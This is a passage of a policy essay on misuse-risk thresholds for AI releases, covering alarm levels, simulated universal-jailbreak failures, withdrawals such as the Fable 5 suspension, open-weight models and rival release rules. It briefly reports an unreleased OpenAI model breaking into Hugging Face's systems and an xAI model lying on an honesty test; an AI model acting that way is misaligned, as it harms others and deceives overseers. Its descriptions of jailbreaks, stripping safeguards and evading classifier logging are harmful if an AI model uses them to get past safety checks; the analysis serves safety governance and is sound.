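The alarm level is also a limit on release. If the assistant added $60 million a year from the start, the developer would meet the first policy, because that is below T. But if the safeguards failed on the first day, the risk would reach $105 million before the correction was complete. Under these assumptions, a developer that wants to stay below $100 million cannot release an assistant that adds more than $55 million a year.

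The alarm level depends heavily on how fast the risk grows. If the risk grows by $40 million a month, the alarm level falls to $40 million, the assistant's starting risk, which leaves the developer no room. At $50 million a month, it falls to $25 million, and the developer should not have released the assistant. If the developer could shorten its response and correct a failure within a month of its starting, the alarm level at that same growth rate would be $50 million, and it could release the assistant.

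Errors in the estimate also reduce the margin. If the true risk could be 50% higher than the estimate, the developer would have to act at an estimate of about $37 million, which is below the estimate at release. Most estimates of misuse risk are less certain than that, so a developer would have to either use a cautious estimate or start with a risk far below T.

### The simulated failure

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards to find out how quickly the risk could grow. Novices begin attempts at random times while the safeguards work normally, and some succeed while others fail. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak becomes available, and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers keep their progress and continue at the faster pace that the unguarded assistant allows. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the frequency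 of successful attacks changes.

In the example, the risk passes T three months after the jailbreak appears and later levels off at a higher rate. The delay occurs because even attackers who are halfway through an attempt need time to finish it, and those just starting may need many more weeks. A developer that takes one month to correct the deployment could therefore take almost two months to notice the failure and still finish before the risk passes T.

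The three months depend on example figures for the number of attempts, their length and their chances of success, so they are not a finding about the real world. A developer would have to rerun the simulation with its own figures, which are uncertain for the reasons given in the previous section. If most attempts took three weeks instead of many months, the curve would rise much sooner.

The risk also doesn't have to rise in a straight line, though it does in the example with the alarm level. If it hardly moves for six weeks and then climbs steeply, a developer that extends the trend from those six weeks will think it has plenty of time. This is a good reason to base the alarm on the worst-case forecast rather than the latest trend.

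Like the estimate of risk, the simulation assumes a fixed number of attempts, but news of a working jailbreak could attract more attackers. New attackers would start from scratch, so most of the harm they add would come later, and a quick correction might stop many of them. But someone who had abandoned an attempt because of the safeguards could resume it where they left off.

The published pseudo-code also seems to contain an error. For an attacker already at work when the jailbreak appears, it adds the earlier chance of success to a figure that already includes it. An attacker's chance could jump from 3% to 6% at that moment without the attacker doing anything. This overstates the risk, so a simulation with the error would tend to show the risk passing T too early. The error may be only in the printed version.

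### When correction falls short

The developer can correct only the failures it notices. If someone posts a jailbreak on social media, the red team will probably find it. A small group that keeps a jailbreak to itself may leave no trace, particularly if the method also stops the classifiers from logging the group's requests. The red team might find the same weakness independently, but it may not do so within two weeks or even two months. In the example, an unnoticed failure would raise the added risk to $310 million after nine months, the same as for an assistant without safeguards.

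Keeping records lets a developer look for earlier uses of a jailbreak it has just discovered. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this change had real costs with customers. But if a developer deletes the records after 30 days, it cannot trace an attacker who got all the help they needed six weeks ago.

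A correction may also fail. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. A developer in this position has made a correction within the grace period but has no independent evidence that it reduced the risk.

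Some weaknesses may be impossible to repair within a month. After it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak can score higher on this scale if it has "no near-term mitigation" because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to repair. In that case, the developer can meet its deadline only by restricting access.

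Restriction is therefore the more dependable half of the promise, and it can be partial. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers higher risk, so they get less help with cybersecurity while other users keep theirs. This works only if the developer can tell which accounts are dangerous. Otherwise it has to restrict everyone, which is expensive. A company that has to choose between missing its deadline and withdrawing its main product will be tempted to doubt the risk estimate.

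Attackers keep what they have already learned even after a complete withdrawal. Suppose an attacker is 40 weeks into a 60-week attempt from the worked example, in which the safeguards double the time an attacker needs. A universal jailbreak then appears, and the developer repairs the weakness four weeks later.

If the jailbreak had never appeared, the attempt would have had a 6% chance of success. If the attacker uses it to work at the faster pace for four weeks and then slows down again, the chance is about 6.6%. If the attacker instead spends those four weeks asking every question they expect to need and saves the answers, the chance is 9%, the same as if the developer had never fixed the weakness.

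Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers gain little from more than a fixed number of answers a day. The assumption is reasonable for troubleshooting, because a person cannot ask why an experiment failed before it has failed, but less reasonable for a list of instructions. The true figure for most attackers is probably between 6.6% and 9%.

The risk can therefore keep rising for a while after the developer fixes the weakness, as attackers act on what they learned. If the risk kept rising at the same rate for another half-month, the alarm level in the example would drop from $55 million to $40 million. A developer that treats the correction as complete on the day the new classifier goes live will set its alarm too high.

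### A limit at every moment or over a year

Whether a brief rise breaks the limit depends on the period that T covers. The $100 million in the example is a yearly rate, and a rate can apply to a month in the same way that a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour for a minute. An assistant that spends one month at a rate of $130 million and eleven months at $40 million averages $47.5 million over the year:

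(1 × 130 + 11 × 40) ÷ 12 = 47.5

The developer broke the limit for a month if T limits the rate at every moment, but stayed below half the limit if T applies to the expected harm over a year. Even the developer that waited until the risk was above T and let it reach $145 million would average only about $55 million over 12 months if its correction returned the risk to $40 million.

Clymer and colleagues express risk per year but argue that it stays below T throughout the deployment, so they seem to intend the stricter limit. A yearly average is easier to meet and arguably closer to what matters, since the expected number of victims depends on the whole year rather than its worst week. But it would also allow a developer to leave a dangerous failure uncorrected because risk had been low in previous months. If the rate were $40 million for eleven months, it could reach $700 million in the twelfth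 and the average would still be only $95 million. A developer has to choose between the two limits before anything goes wrong, and if it chooses the yearly average, it should probably add a ceiling on the rate.

### Attacks that take days

The correction argument depends on attackers being slow. If they are not, Clymer and colleagues say a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough. They leave this problem to future work.

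Cyberattacks are the obvious example of misuse that could be finished within a one-month grace period. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it simulated a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours by hand, according to Digital Today. A novice attacking a real company, rather than an expert in a controlled environment, might need far longer, but even two weeks would fit well within the grace period.

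Such attacks raise the risk almost all at once. Suppose the added risk in the example went from $40 million to $310 million on the day the jailbreak appeared. No alarm level below T would help, because the risk would pass both at the same moment. The developer could keep the risk below T throughout only if the assistant were below T even without safeguards, in which case it would not need them, or if the developer could show that the safeguards would not fail.

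A yearly limit leaves the developer more room for failures. One failure that lasts a month and a half would raise the yearly average to about $74 million. Two would raise it to $107.5 million, which is above T. If the developer could notice and correct each failure within three days, ten failures in a year would bring the average to only about $62 million. For fast attacks, a developer would therefore have to forecast how often its safeguards will fail in a year and how long each failure will last, and neither figure appears in the 2025 safety case.

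Two of the four measures in Anthropic's draft severity scale describe how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem. One is how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The other is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, ranging from techniques that are already public to those that require months of specialist work. The remaining two measure how much help the jailbreak gives and for how many kinds of task. Anthropic combines the measures into five levels, each several times more serious than the one below.

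A developer could give each level its own grace period, such as a day for the highest and a month for the lowest. Anthropic has only partly done this. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promises to begin preliminary measures immediately once it has confirmed that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, by which time the risk has long since passed any reasonable T.

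### How quickly jailbreaks and repairs have come

Expert red teams have usually needed hours to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over seven hours in the later one. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

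The time it takes to jailbreak a model varies widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes, while those from others took closer to five hours. The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours. A company's best figure may therefore be a poor guide to its protection against a different kind of misuse.

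Claude Fable 5 did better. The American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards before release. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but said that someone probably would eventually. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and the safeguards were the strongest it had used on any model.

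The number of hours an expert needs to develop an attack does not show how soon after release one will appear, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But novices can use an attack that somebody else posts, and one that takes an expert a single working day could appear in the first week after release. For most of the systems tested up to 2025, then, the sudden failure in the simulation seems to be something a developer should expect, perhaps several times a year, rather than a remote worst case.

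There is much less evidence on repairs. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 after the institute's discovery, but The Decoder gives no dates for the updates. Companies also describe their methods without saying how long they take. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and was still testing during deployment. This resembles the continuous testing policy in the 2025 safety case. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to confirm they no longer worked, which is a sensible way to check whether a correction has lasted.

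Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement came with a new model, not from a repair to one already in use. To judge whether a month is realistic, an outsider would need to know when the developer learned of each serious jailbreak, when it deployed a repair and when independent testers confirmed it. The developer could easily publish those three dates, at least some time after the repair.

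### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it because the American government had ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This was not the kind of correction that the safety case describes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had released only to trusted partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order had come from the Commerce Department.

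The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. When it suspended access, the company said nobody had told it of a jailbreak that had led to harm. It also objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

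The suspension was therefore not the developer's response to misuse, and no known estimate of risk had passed a limit. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether officials thought the risk was higher than Anthropic did or had decided to tolerate less of it.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Bloomberg reported the next day that both models were unavailable to all customers. A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model within about a day, far faster than the one-month grace period requires. But Anthropic was acting under a legal order, and a company acting on its own forecast would first have to agree internally that the forecast was right.

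Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconveniences users. The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had studied closely, and is not a reason to expect the same result against a new one.

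There appears to be no public case of a developer withdrawing a widely released model because misuse had pushed its estimated risk towards a limit set in advance. The risk may never have come close enough, or companies without a threshold T may not know when it has. Withdrawal, the most drastic correction in the safety case, remains untested as a voluntary decision.

### Models that nobody can recall

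The correction argument fails for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall or repair copies that people have downloaded. It can release an improved version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of these models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once the weights are public.

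Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards to begin with. Users can disable separate classifiers, and basic techniques cheaply remove a model's training to refuse. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users don't have to do this work themselves, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download.

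Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The usual safeguards for a model in the yellow zone work only while the developer hosts it. They say that if a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the wider ecosystem has to respond, because the release cannot be reversed.

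Some responses lower the estimated risk by reducing the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. For example, sellers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and operators of power stations can repair the flaws that a model is good at finding. But these measures depend on other people and could take years, so a developer can hardly promise them within a month.

The developer therefore has to make its whole argument before release. Its worst-case forecast must cover as long as people might use the model, rather than just the next month, and must assume that they will remove the safeguards. In the worked example, the assistant adds $40 million a year with safeguards and $310 million without them. With a threshold T of $100 million, the developer could offer the assistant as a hosted service if it could correct failures in time, but could not publish the weights.

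Even $310 million may be too low, since attackers can train an open-weight model further on dangerous material. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models in this way before release and to judge them by the most dangerous version they can produce. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI did something similar with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and that the versions it deliberately trained for harmful use did not reach its threshold for high capability. The test gives some reassurance, but only about attackers who are no better at such training than OpenAI's staff and who use today's tools.

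Because of these differences, Tse and colleagues recommend that an open-weight model be considered dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The limit on harm, T, can stay the same, but it implies a lower capability threshold when the developer cannot rely on safeguards or later corrections. Risk also adds up faster over successive open-weight releases, because old models remain in circulation, whereas a hosted model stops adding to the total when its developer retires it.

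Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the more durable protections, according to Tse and colleagues, because undoing a model's refusals cannot restore knowledge it never had. Models trained on filtered data have resisted harmful retraining much better than models that developers tried to make safe afterwards. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget. However, a user can still give a filtered model the missing information, for instance by connecting it to a collection of scientific papers.

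A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after it had completed its safety tests. During the hosted stage, a developer can still correct mistakes and may learn how people try to misuse the model. But it cannot learn how people who are waiting for the weights will use the model, and a few months of hosting will not reveal attacks that take years to prepare.

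## Why release is made to depend on the threshold

A developer could estimate the risk of misuse, publish the figure and release the system anyway. If it instead holds the system back because the estimate is above T, it needs a reason to let that comparison decide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some level of expected harm from misuse is too much to impose on people outside the company and its customers.
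2. A developer that releases a system above that level imposes this harm on them.
3. The developer can estimate the added risk well enough to compare it with that level.
4. Whoever set the level, T, already took the benefits of AI systems into account, so the developer does not have to weigh them again at each release.
5. The developer should therefore release a system, and keep it available, only while the estimated risk is below T.

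Under this conclusion, a risk below T is necessary for release but not sufficient. A developer might still be wrong to release a system whose risk is below T if, for example, a cheap safeguard would remove half of the remaining risk.

### Testing the premises

The claim that some harm is too much to impose on outsiders rests on their never having agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues mention that organisations sometimes accept a risk because the people affected have consented. Consent cannot justify the risk of large-scale misuse, because the victims of an epidemic, for example, could be anyone in the world.

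Someone who judges actions only by their total consequences will reject the premise that some level of harm is too much in itself. On this view, a system that causes a thousand deaths is acceptable if it also leads to medicines that save two thousand people. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about fairness, since the people an attacker kills may never have used the system or gained anything from it. It is still hard to say how much harm is too much. But a company that states no limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, as Campos and colleagues point out, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

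One objection is that the attacker, not the developer, imposes the harm. People don't expect power companies to prevent harmful uses of electricity. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI developers cannot answer for every consequence of a general-purpose technology, so they would restrict which harms a threshold covers. They think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event can cause large-scale harm and no other company has built a product on the model and could be held accountable instead. A chat assistant that helps someone make a weapon fits this description. If a criminal abuses a bank's customer-service program built on the same model, the bank may be better able than the developer to prevent it.

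The weakest premise is that a developer can estimate the risk well enough, because the expert surveys showed that estimates of misuse risk are poor. Anthropic has said that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. In such a "zone of ambiguity", the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer has to add safeguards or wait if it must show that the risk is below T, but it can release the model if critics must show that the risk is above T.

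A safety case requires the developer to show that a system's risk is below the threshold before releasing it. If the evidence is weak, the system is held back, which keeps the rule effective but may deny users a system that is safe.

The claim about benefits is only partly true. T measures only harm, so benefits can affect the decision only through the level chosen for T, and one level cannot suit every system. Suppose T is $100 million of harm a year and two assistants would each add $110 million. The rule blocks both, even if one writes slightly better emails and the other designs vaccines.

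The developer can account for some benefits in the estimate, because vaccines that reduce deaths from a biological attack, for example, also reduce the added risk. For other benefits, it would have to ask for a higher T before making its next estimate. Koessler and colleagues, however, allow that a company might weigh the benefits a second time and, if they are substantial, keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax.

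### What a limit adds to an estimate

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit on risk as well as estimating it. The most persuasive is that a company has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Suppose a company spends a year building a model and then estimates that it would add $130 million a year in damage. Without a limit, its staff can point out that this is a tiny fraction of the world's losses to cybercrime, or that customers are waiting. If the company had already set a limit of $100 million a year, it would have to reduce the risk, hold the model back or explain why it had changed its mind.

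A limit also connects the risk estimate to a decision, because without one a company can report a high risk and carry on. Williams and Freund warn in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that a developer could publish a report concluding that risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment. They expect this would provoke a much weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause.

Campos and colleagues argue that without a well-defined risk tolerance, risk can gradually grow while safeguards become less and less adequate. Suppose the first version of an assistant adds $15 million a year to the risk, and each new version adds $15 million more than the last. Every version looks only slightly riskier than the one before, but the tenth adds $150 million a year. A limit of $100 million a year would prevent the release of the seventh version, which would add $105 million.

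Koessler and colleagues also argue that risk thresholds let a company treat different dangers alike, because it can measure them all in the same unit. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking might, without noticing, accept 5 expected deaths a year from one and 500 from the other. Moving safety staff to the more dangerous area would save more lives. But as they concede, risk estimates alone would reveal this imbalance, so the argument is a reason to estimate risk rather than to set a limit.

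Finally, a limit on risk leaves the developer free to choose its safeguards and to replace them when it finds better ones. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each level of capability, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks instead for a strong argument about the risk. An argument is harder for an inspector to check than a list of controls. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators might need to produce their own risk estimates to check compliance.

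### Four rival rules

A developer could also decide on release without a threshold. The differences are easiest to see with an example (all figures invented). An assistant with its current safeguards would add $130 million a year in expected damage and bring society $2 billion a year in benefits. The developer could add three more safeguards:

- A better output classifier would cost $20 million a year and prevent $50 million in damage.
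- Staff review of suspicious accounts would cost $30 million and prevent another $20 million.
- Vetting every user in person would cost $400 million and prevent another $10 million.

A second, more capable assistant would add $500 million a year. Its benefits are the same, and so are the costs and effects of the safeguards.

A developer could weigh costs and benefits at each release. For example, under its 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, Google would proceed despite a material risk of harm only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". A developer following such a rule carefully would add the classifier, which prevents more damage than it costs, but not the staff review. It would then release either assistant, since the benefits far exceed the remaining damage.

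Another rule requires developers to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. The developer keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Staff review costs 1.5 times the damage it prevents, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, while vetting in person costs 40 times the damage it prevents. The rule does not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Koessler and colleagues report that critics have called ALARP vague and accused it of stifling innovation.

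A rule could also require a developer to use the best available safeguards. On a strict reading, the developer would need all three safeguards and would spend $400 million a year on vetting to prevent $10 million in damage.

The last rule is reasonable care, the standard courts commonly apply in negligence cases. A developer must do what a careful developer would do in its position. If careful companies generally use the better classifier but not the staff review, the classifier may be enough. Courts usually apply this standard after someone has been hurt, so a developer cannot be sure in advance what it requires. Damages also do little for the victims of an attack that kills thousands.

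| Rule | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits at each release | Released at $80m | Released at $450m |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Released at $60m | Released at $430m |
| Best available safeguards | Released at $50m | Released at $420m |
| Reasonable care | Probably released at $80m | Probably released at $450m |
| Threshold of $100m | Released at $80m | Not released |
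| Threshold of $100m, with ALARP below it | Released at $60m | Not released |

The threshold is one of the more lenient rules for the first assistant, but it matters for the second, because all four rules without a ceiling allow a release that adds more than $400 million a year in harm. A developer can follow all four and still cause enormous harm if its model is dangerous enough and the available safeguards are weak.

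However, by blocking the second assistant, the ceiling gives up more than $1.5 billion a year in net benefits. A defender of the threshold can reply that the benefit figure comes from a company that wants to sell the product, and that others would suffer the damage. A critic can answer that if people would knowingly accept $450 million in damage for $2 billion in benefits, T is too low. The case for a ceiling is therefore strongest where the possible harm is catastrophic and the benefits are hard to verify.

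### A ceiling with continued reduction below it

A common complaint about thresholds is that they allow any risk below the limit. Suppose the first assistant had started out causing $95 million in damage a year instead of $130 million. The developer could release it under the threshold with no new safeguards, even though a classifier costing $20 million would prevent $50 million in damage.

Many industries avoid this by using two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, while a risk below the lower limit doesn't have to be reduced further. The operator must make any risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, the risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

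With an upper limit of $100 million and a lower limit of $10 million, the developer of the $95 million assistant would have to add the classifier and probably the staff review, which would bring the risk down to $25 million. It would not have to vet users in person. But if a new method reduced the cost of vetting from $400 million to $15 million, the developer would probably have to vet them too. The duty therefore grows as safeguards become cheaper, while T stays the same.

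This largely answers the complaint. Developers and regulators would still argue about what is grossly disproportionate, but the ceiling would limit how much harm a lenient interpretation could allow. A regulator could also attach other duties to the middle range. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might have to gather particular information or notify someone inside or outside it.

### Whether crossing the limit should settle the matter

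Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that developers need to define how much risk is acceptable, but disagree about how binding that limit should be. Campos et al. treat a risk tolerance as a level that developers "commit to not overshoot". As long as risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler et al. want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

Suppose the best estimate for an assistant is $130 million, T is $100 million, and experts' figures range from $20 million to $600 million. A developer bound by Campos and colleagues' rule has to reduce the risk or hold the assistant back. Under the looser rule, the estimate could trigger further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. The developer could also have to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. The developer would consider the estimate alongside its capability thresholds and other matters,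 and might still release the assistant.

The two proposals are closer in practice than this suggests, since both have developers act mainly on measurable signs such as test scores. They differ when a risk estimate is above the limit but the company doubts it. Every estimate of misuse risk is doubtful, so a company that may overrule its limit whenever it distrusts the estimate has hardly any limit. The looser rule is much more convincing if someone outside the company has to agree to the exception, which Koessler and colleagues allow for but do not require.

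### Why outsiders have to check the estimate

When a limit is fixed in advance, a company can no longer argue that $130 million is acceptable, but it may be tempted to look for reasons to think that the true figure is lower. It can do this without lying, because optimism compounds across the inputs just as caution does. If staff lower each of four inputs by 10%, which nobody could call unreasonable, the result falls from $130 million to about $85 million and the assistant passes.

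There is evidence that companies feel this pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, wrote that the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. A model over the threshold would have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes this account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the companies, but the admission of pressure comes from Karnofsky, who wanted to defend Anthropic.

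Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor could judge how much a model helps someone plan it, another how much it helps them acquire the materials, and others the later stages. Each assessor would then find it harder to tell which answer would clear the model for release. Companies could also bring in outside assessors, and regulators could verify the result. Campos and colleagues recommend an audit team inside the company that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions.

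Anthropic has accepted part of this. Its policy says that outside reviewers of its risk reports should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for their success. But version 3.0 of the policy requires such a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public report. A model counts as highly capable if it could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. A less capable model could be quite dangerous in the hands of amateurs without triggering a review. Under an April 2026 update to the policy, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

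Gallagher argues that auditors are of little use if the company writes the standard they apply. In American financial auditing, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal agency oversees the board. Gallagher wants a similar arrangement for AI. The analogy supports having outsiders set T as well as check the estimate, which Campos and colleagues also recommend in principle. But outsiders checking the estimate would have no record of the attacks that a new model will make possible, nothing like the bank records and invoices that financial auditors compare with a company's accounts.

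### Waiting for small harms

Some critics doubt that developers need such elaborate forecasts of misuse. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's computers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happens, and the developer can then withdraw the model.

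This argument is reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where a developer sees many small cases. It is weaker for biological attacks, because an attacker may work in private for months and the first visible sign could be the attack itself. A developer that waits for small harms also has to decide in advance how many would make it withdraw the model, so it still needs some kind of limit.

### When rivals would release anyway

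Anthropic gave another objection as its main reason for changing its policy in 2026. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. (How a rival's models should affect the estimate of added risk is a separate question, about the baseline.)

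A company that paused might influence others by its example. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risk seriously, and could have prompted governments or rivals to act. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since it found that its uncertainty about whether its models had crossed a threshold made a weak case for others to act.

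For misuse, the objection is weaker than it seems. Anthropic says that it acted on its own, and "at reasonable costs", when it introduced protections against chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources. Competition did not prevent this. Anthropic's main example of a requirement that no company can meet alone is security against theft by the most capable state hackers. A company can, without contradiction, give up on stopping those hackers for now and still refuse to release a product that would help too many amateurs. The objection is stronger for misuse by well-funded groups, because their attempts to get past safeguards are much harder to resist.

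### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks at acceptable levels. But according to Williams and Freund, every version of the policy had an exception based on competitors' conduct, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency and was later broadened.

Version 3.0 removed the implied promise. The measures needed to keep catastrophic risk low are now recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its deployment plans can go ahead. Anthropic must now show in its risk reports that the benefits justify the risks, so it has moved from a vague threshold towards weighing risks against benefits.

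The company still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to the "highly capable" models that could greatly speed up research, so neither would require a delay if a less capable model added too much risk of misuse. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but does not commit it to doing so.

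These changes had less immediate effect on misuse than they might suggest. Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy does not make clear whether the company would pause if it failed to do so. The policy also no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old one had kept under assessment without a formal threshold.

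Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with honesty but concludes that it has basically given up on hard barriers to release. Both views can be right, because the new policy describes more accurately what Anthropic is likely to do but gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

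### OpenAI's rule and its first critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires, in loose terms, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with "High" capabilities before its release. An internal group assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to release, and the company's leaders may accept or reject that advice. This rule was looser than the one it replaced. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

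At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. After confirming in September that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI released it with stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts.

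This may have been a sensible way to release a model that is also valuable to defenders. But the 2025 framework did not say what would count as adequate at the Critical level, so OpenAI had to set the standard when it already had a model to judge against it. Fixing a limit in advance should prevent this.

OpenAI's decision in August to rewrite the framework was only partly about misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision both to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had misused a product, so a threshold for misuse would not cover such an incident, however serious. A company that delays a model because of an incident like this has not shown that it would delay one because of misuse.

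Much of the public evidence about broken limits also concerns risks other than misuse. Gallagher accuses OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Gallagher also reports that xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty, and a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The difference matters for T because xAI's limit was a number, so anyone could see that its model exceeded it, whereas the dispute with OpenAI was about what a sentence meant.

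## The baseline from which added risk is counted

A developer that limits added risk has to decide what baseline to compare its system with. The same assistant could add $440 million a year in harm compared with one baseline and $40 million compared with another, so the limit is unclear until the developer fixes the baseline.

### Total and added risk

Total risk is all the expected harm from a danger, whatever its source. For biological attacks, it includes harm from state weapons programmes and from groups that never use AI. To estimate added risk, a developer needs to consider only the harm that its assistant changes. If a state laboratory has its own experts and would ignore a chat assistant, its attacks are the same with and without the assistant, so the developer can leave them out of the estimate.

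Added risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk because it only requires a comparison with a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence about their absolute probability, but a comparison can still be informative. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, apply the same idea to organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often can't check either one against actual outcomes, which come too late or cost too much to verify, but they can still compare the two. The comparison can show that the AI system is no worse than the existing process, but not that the existing process was acceptable.

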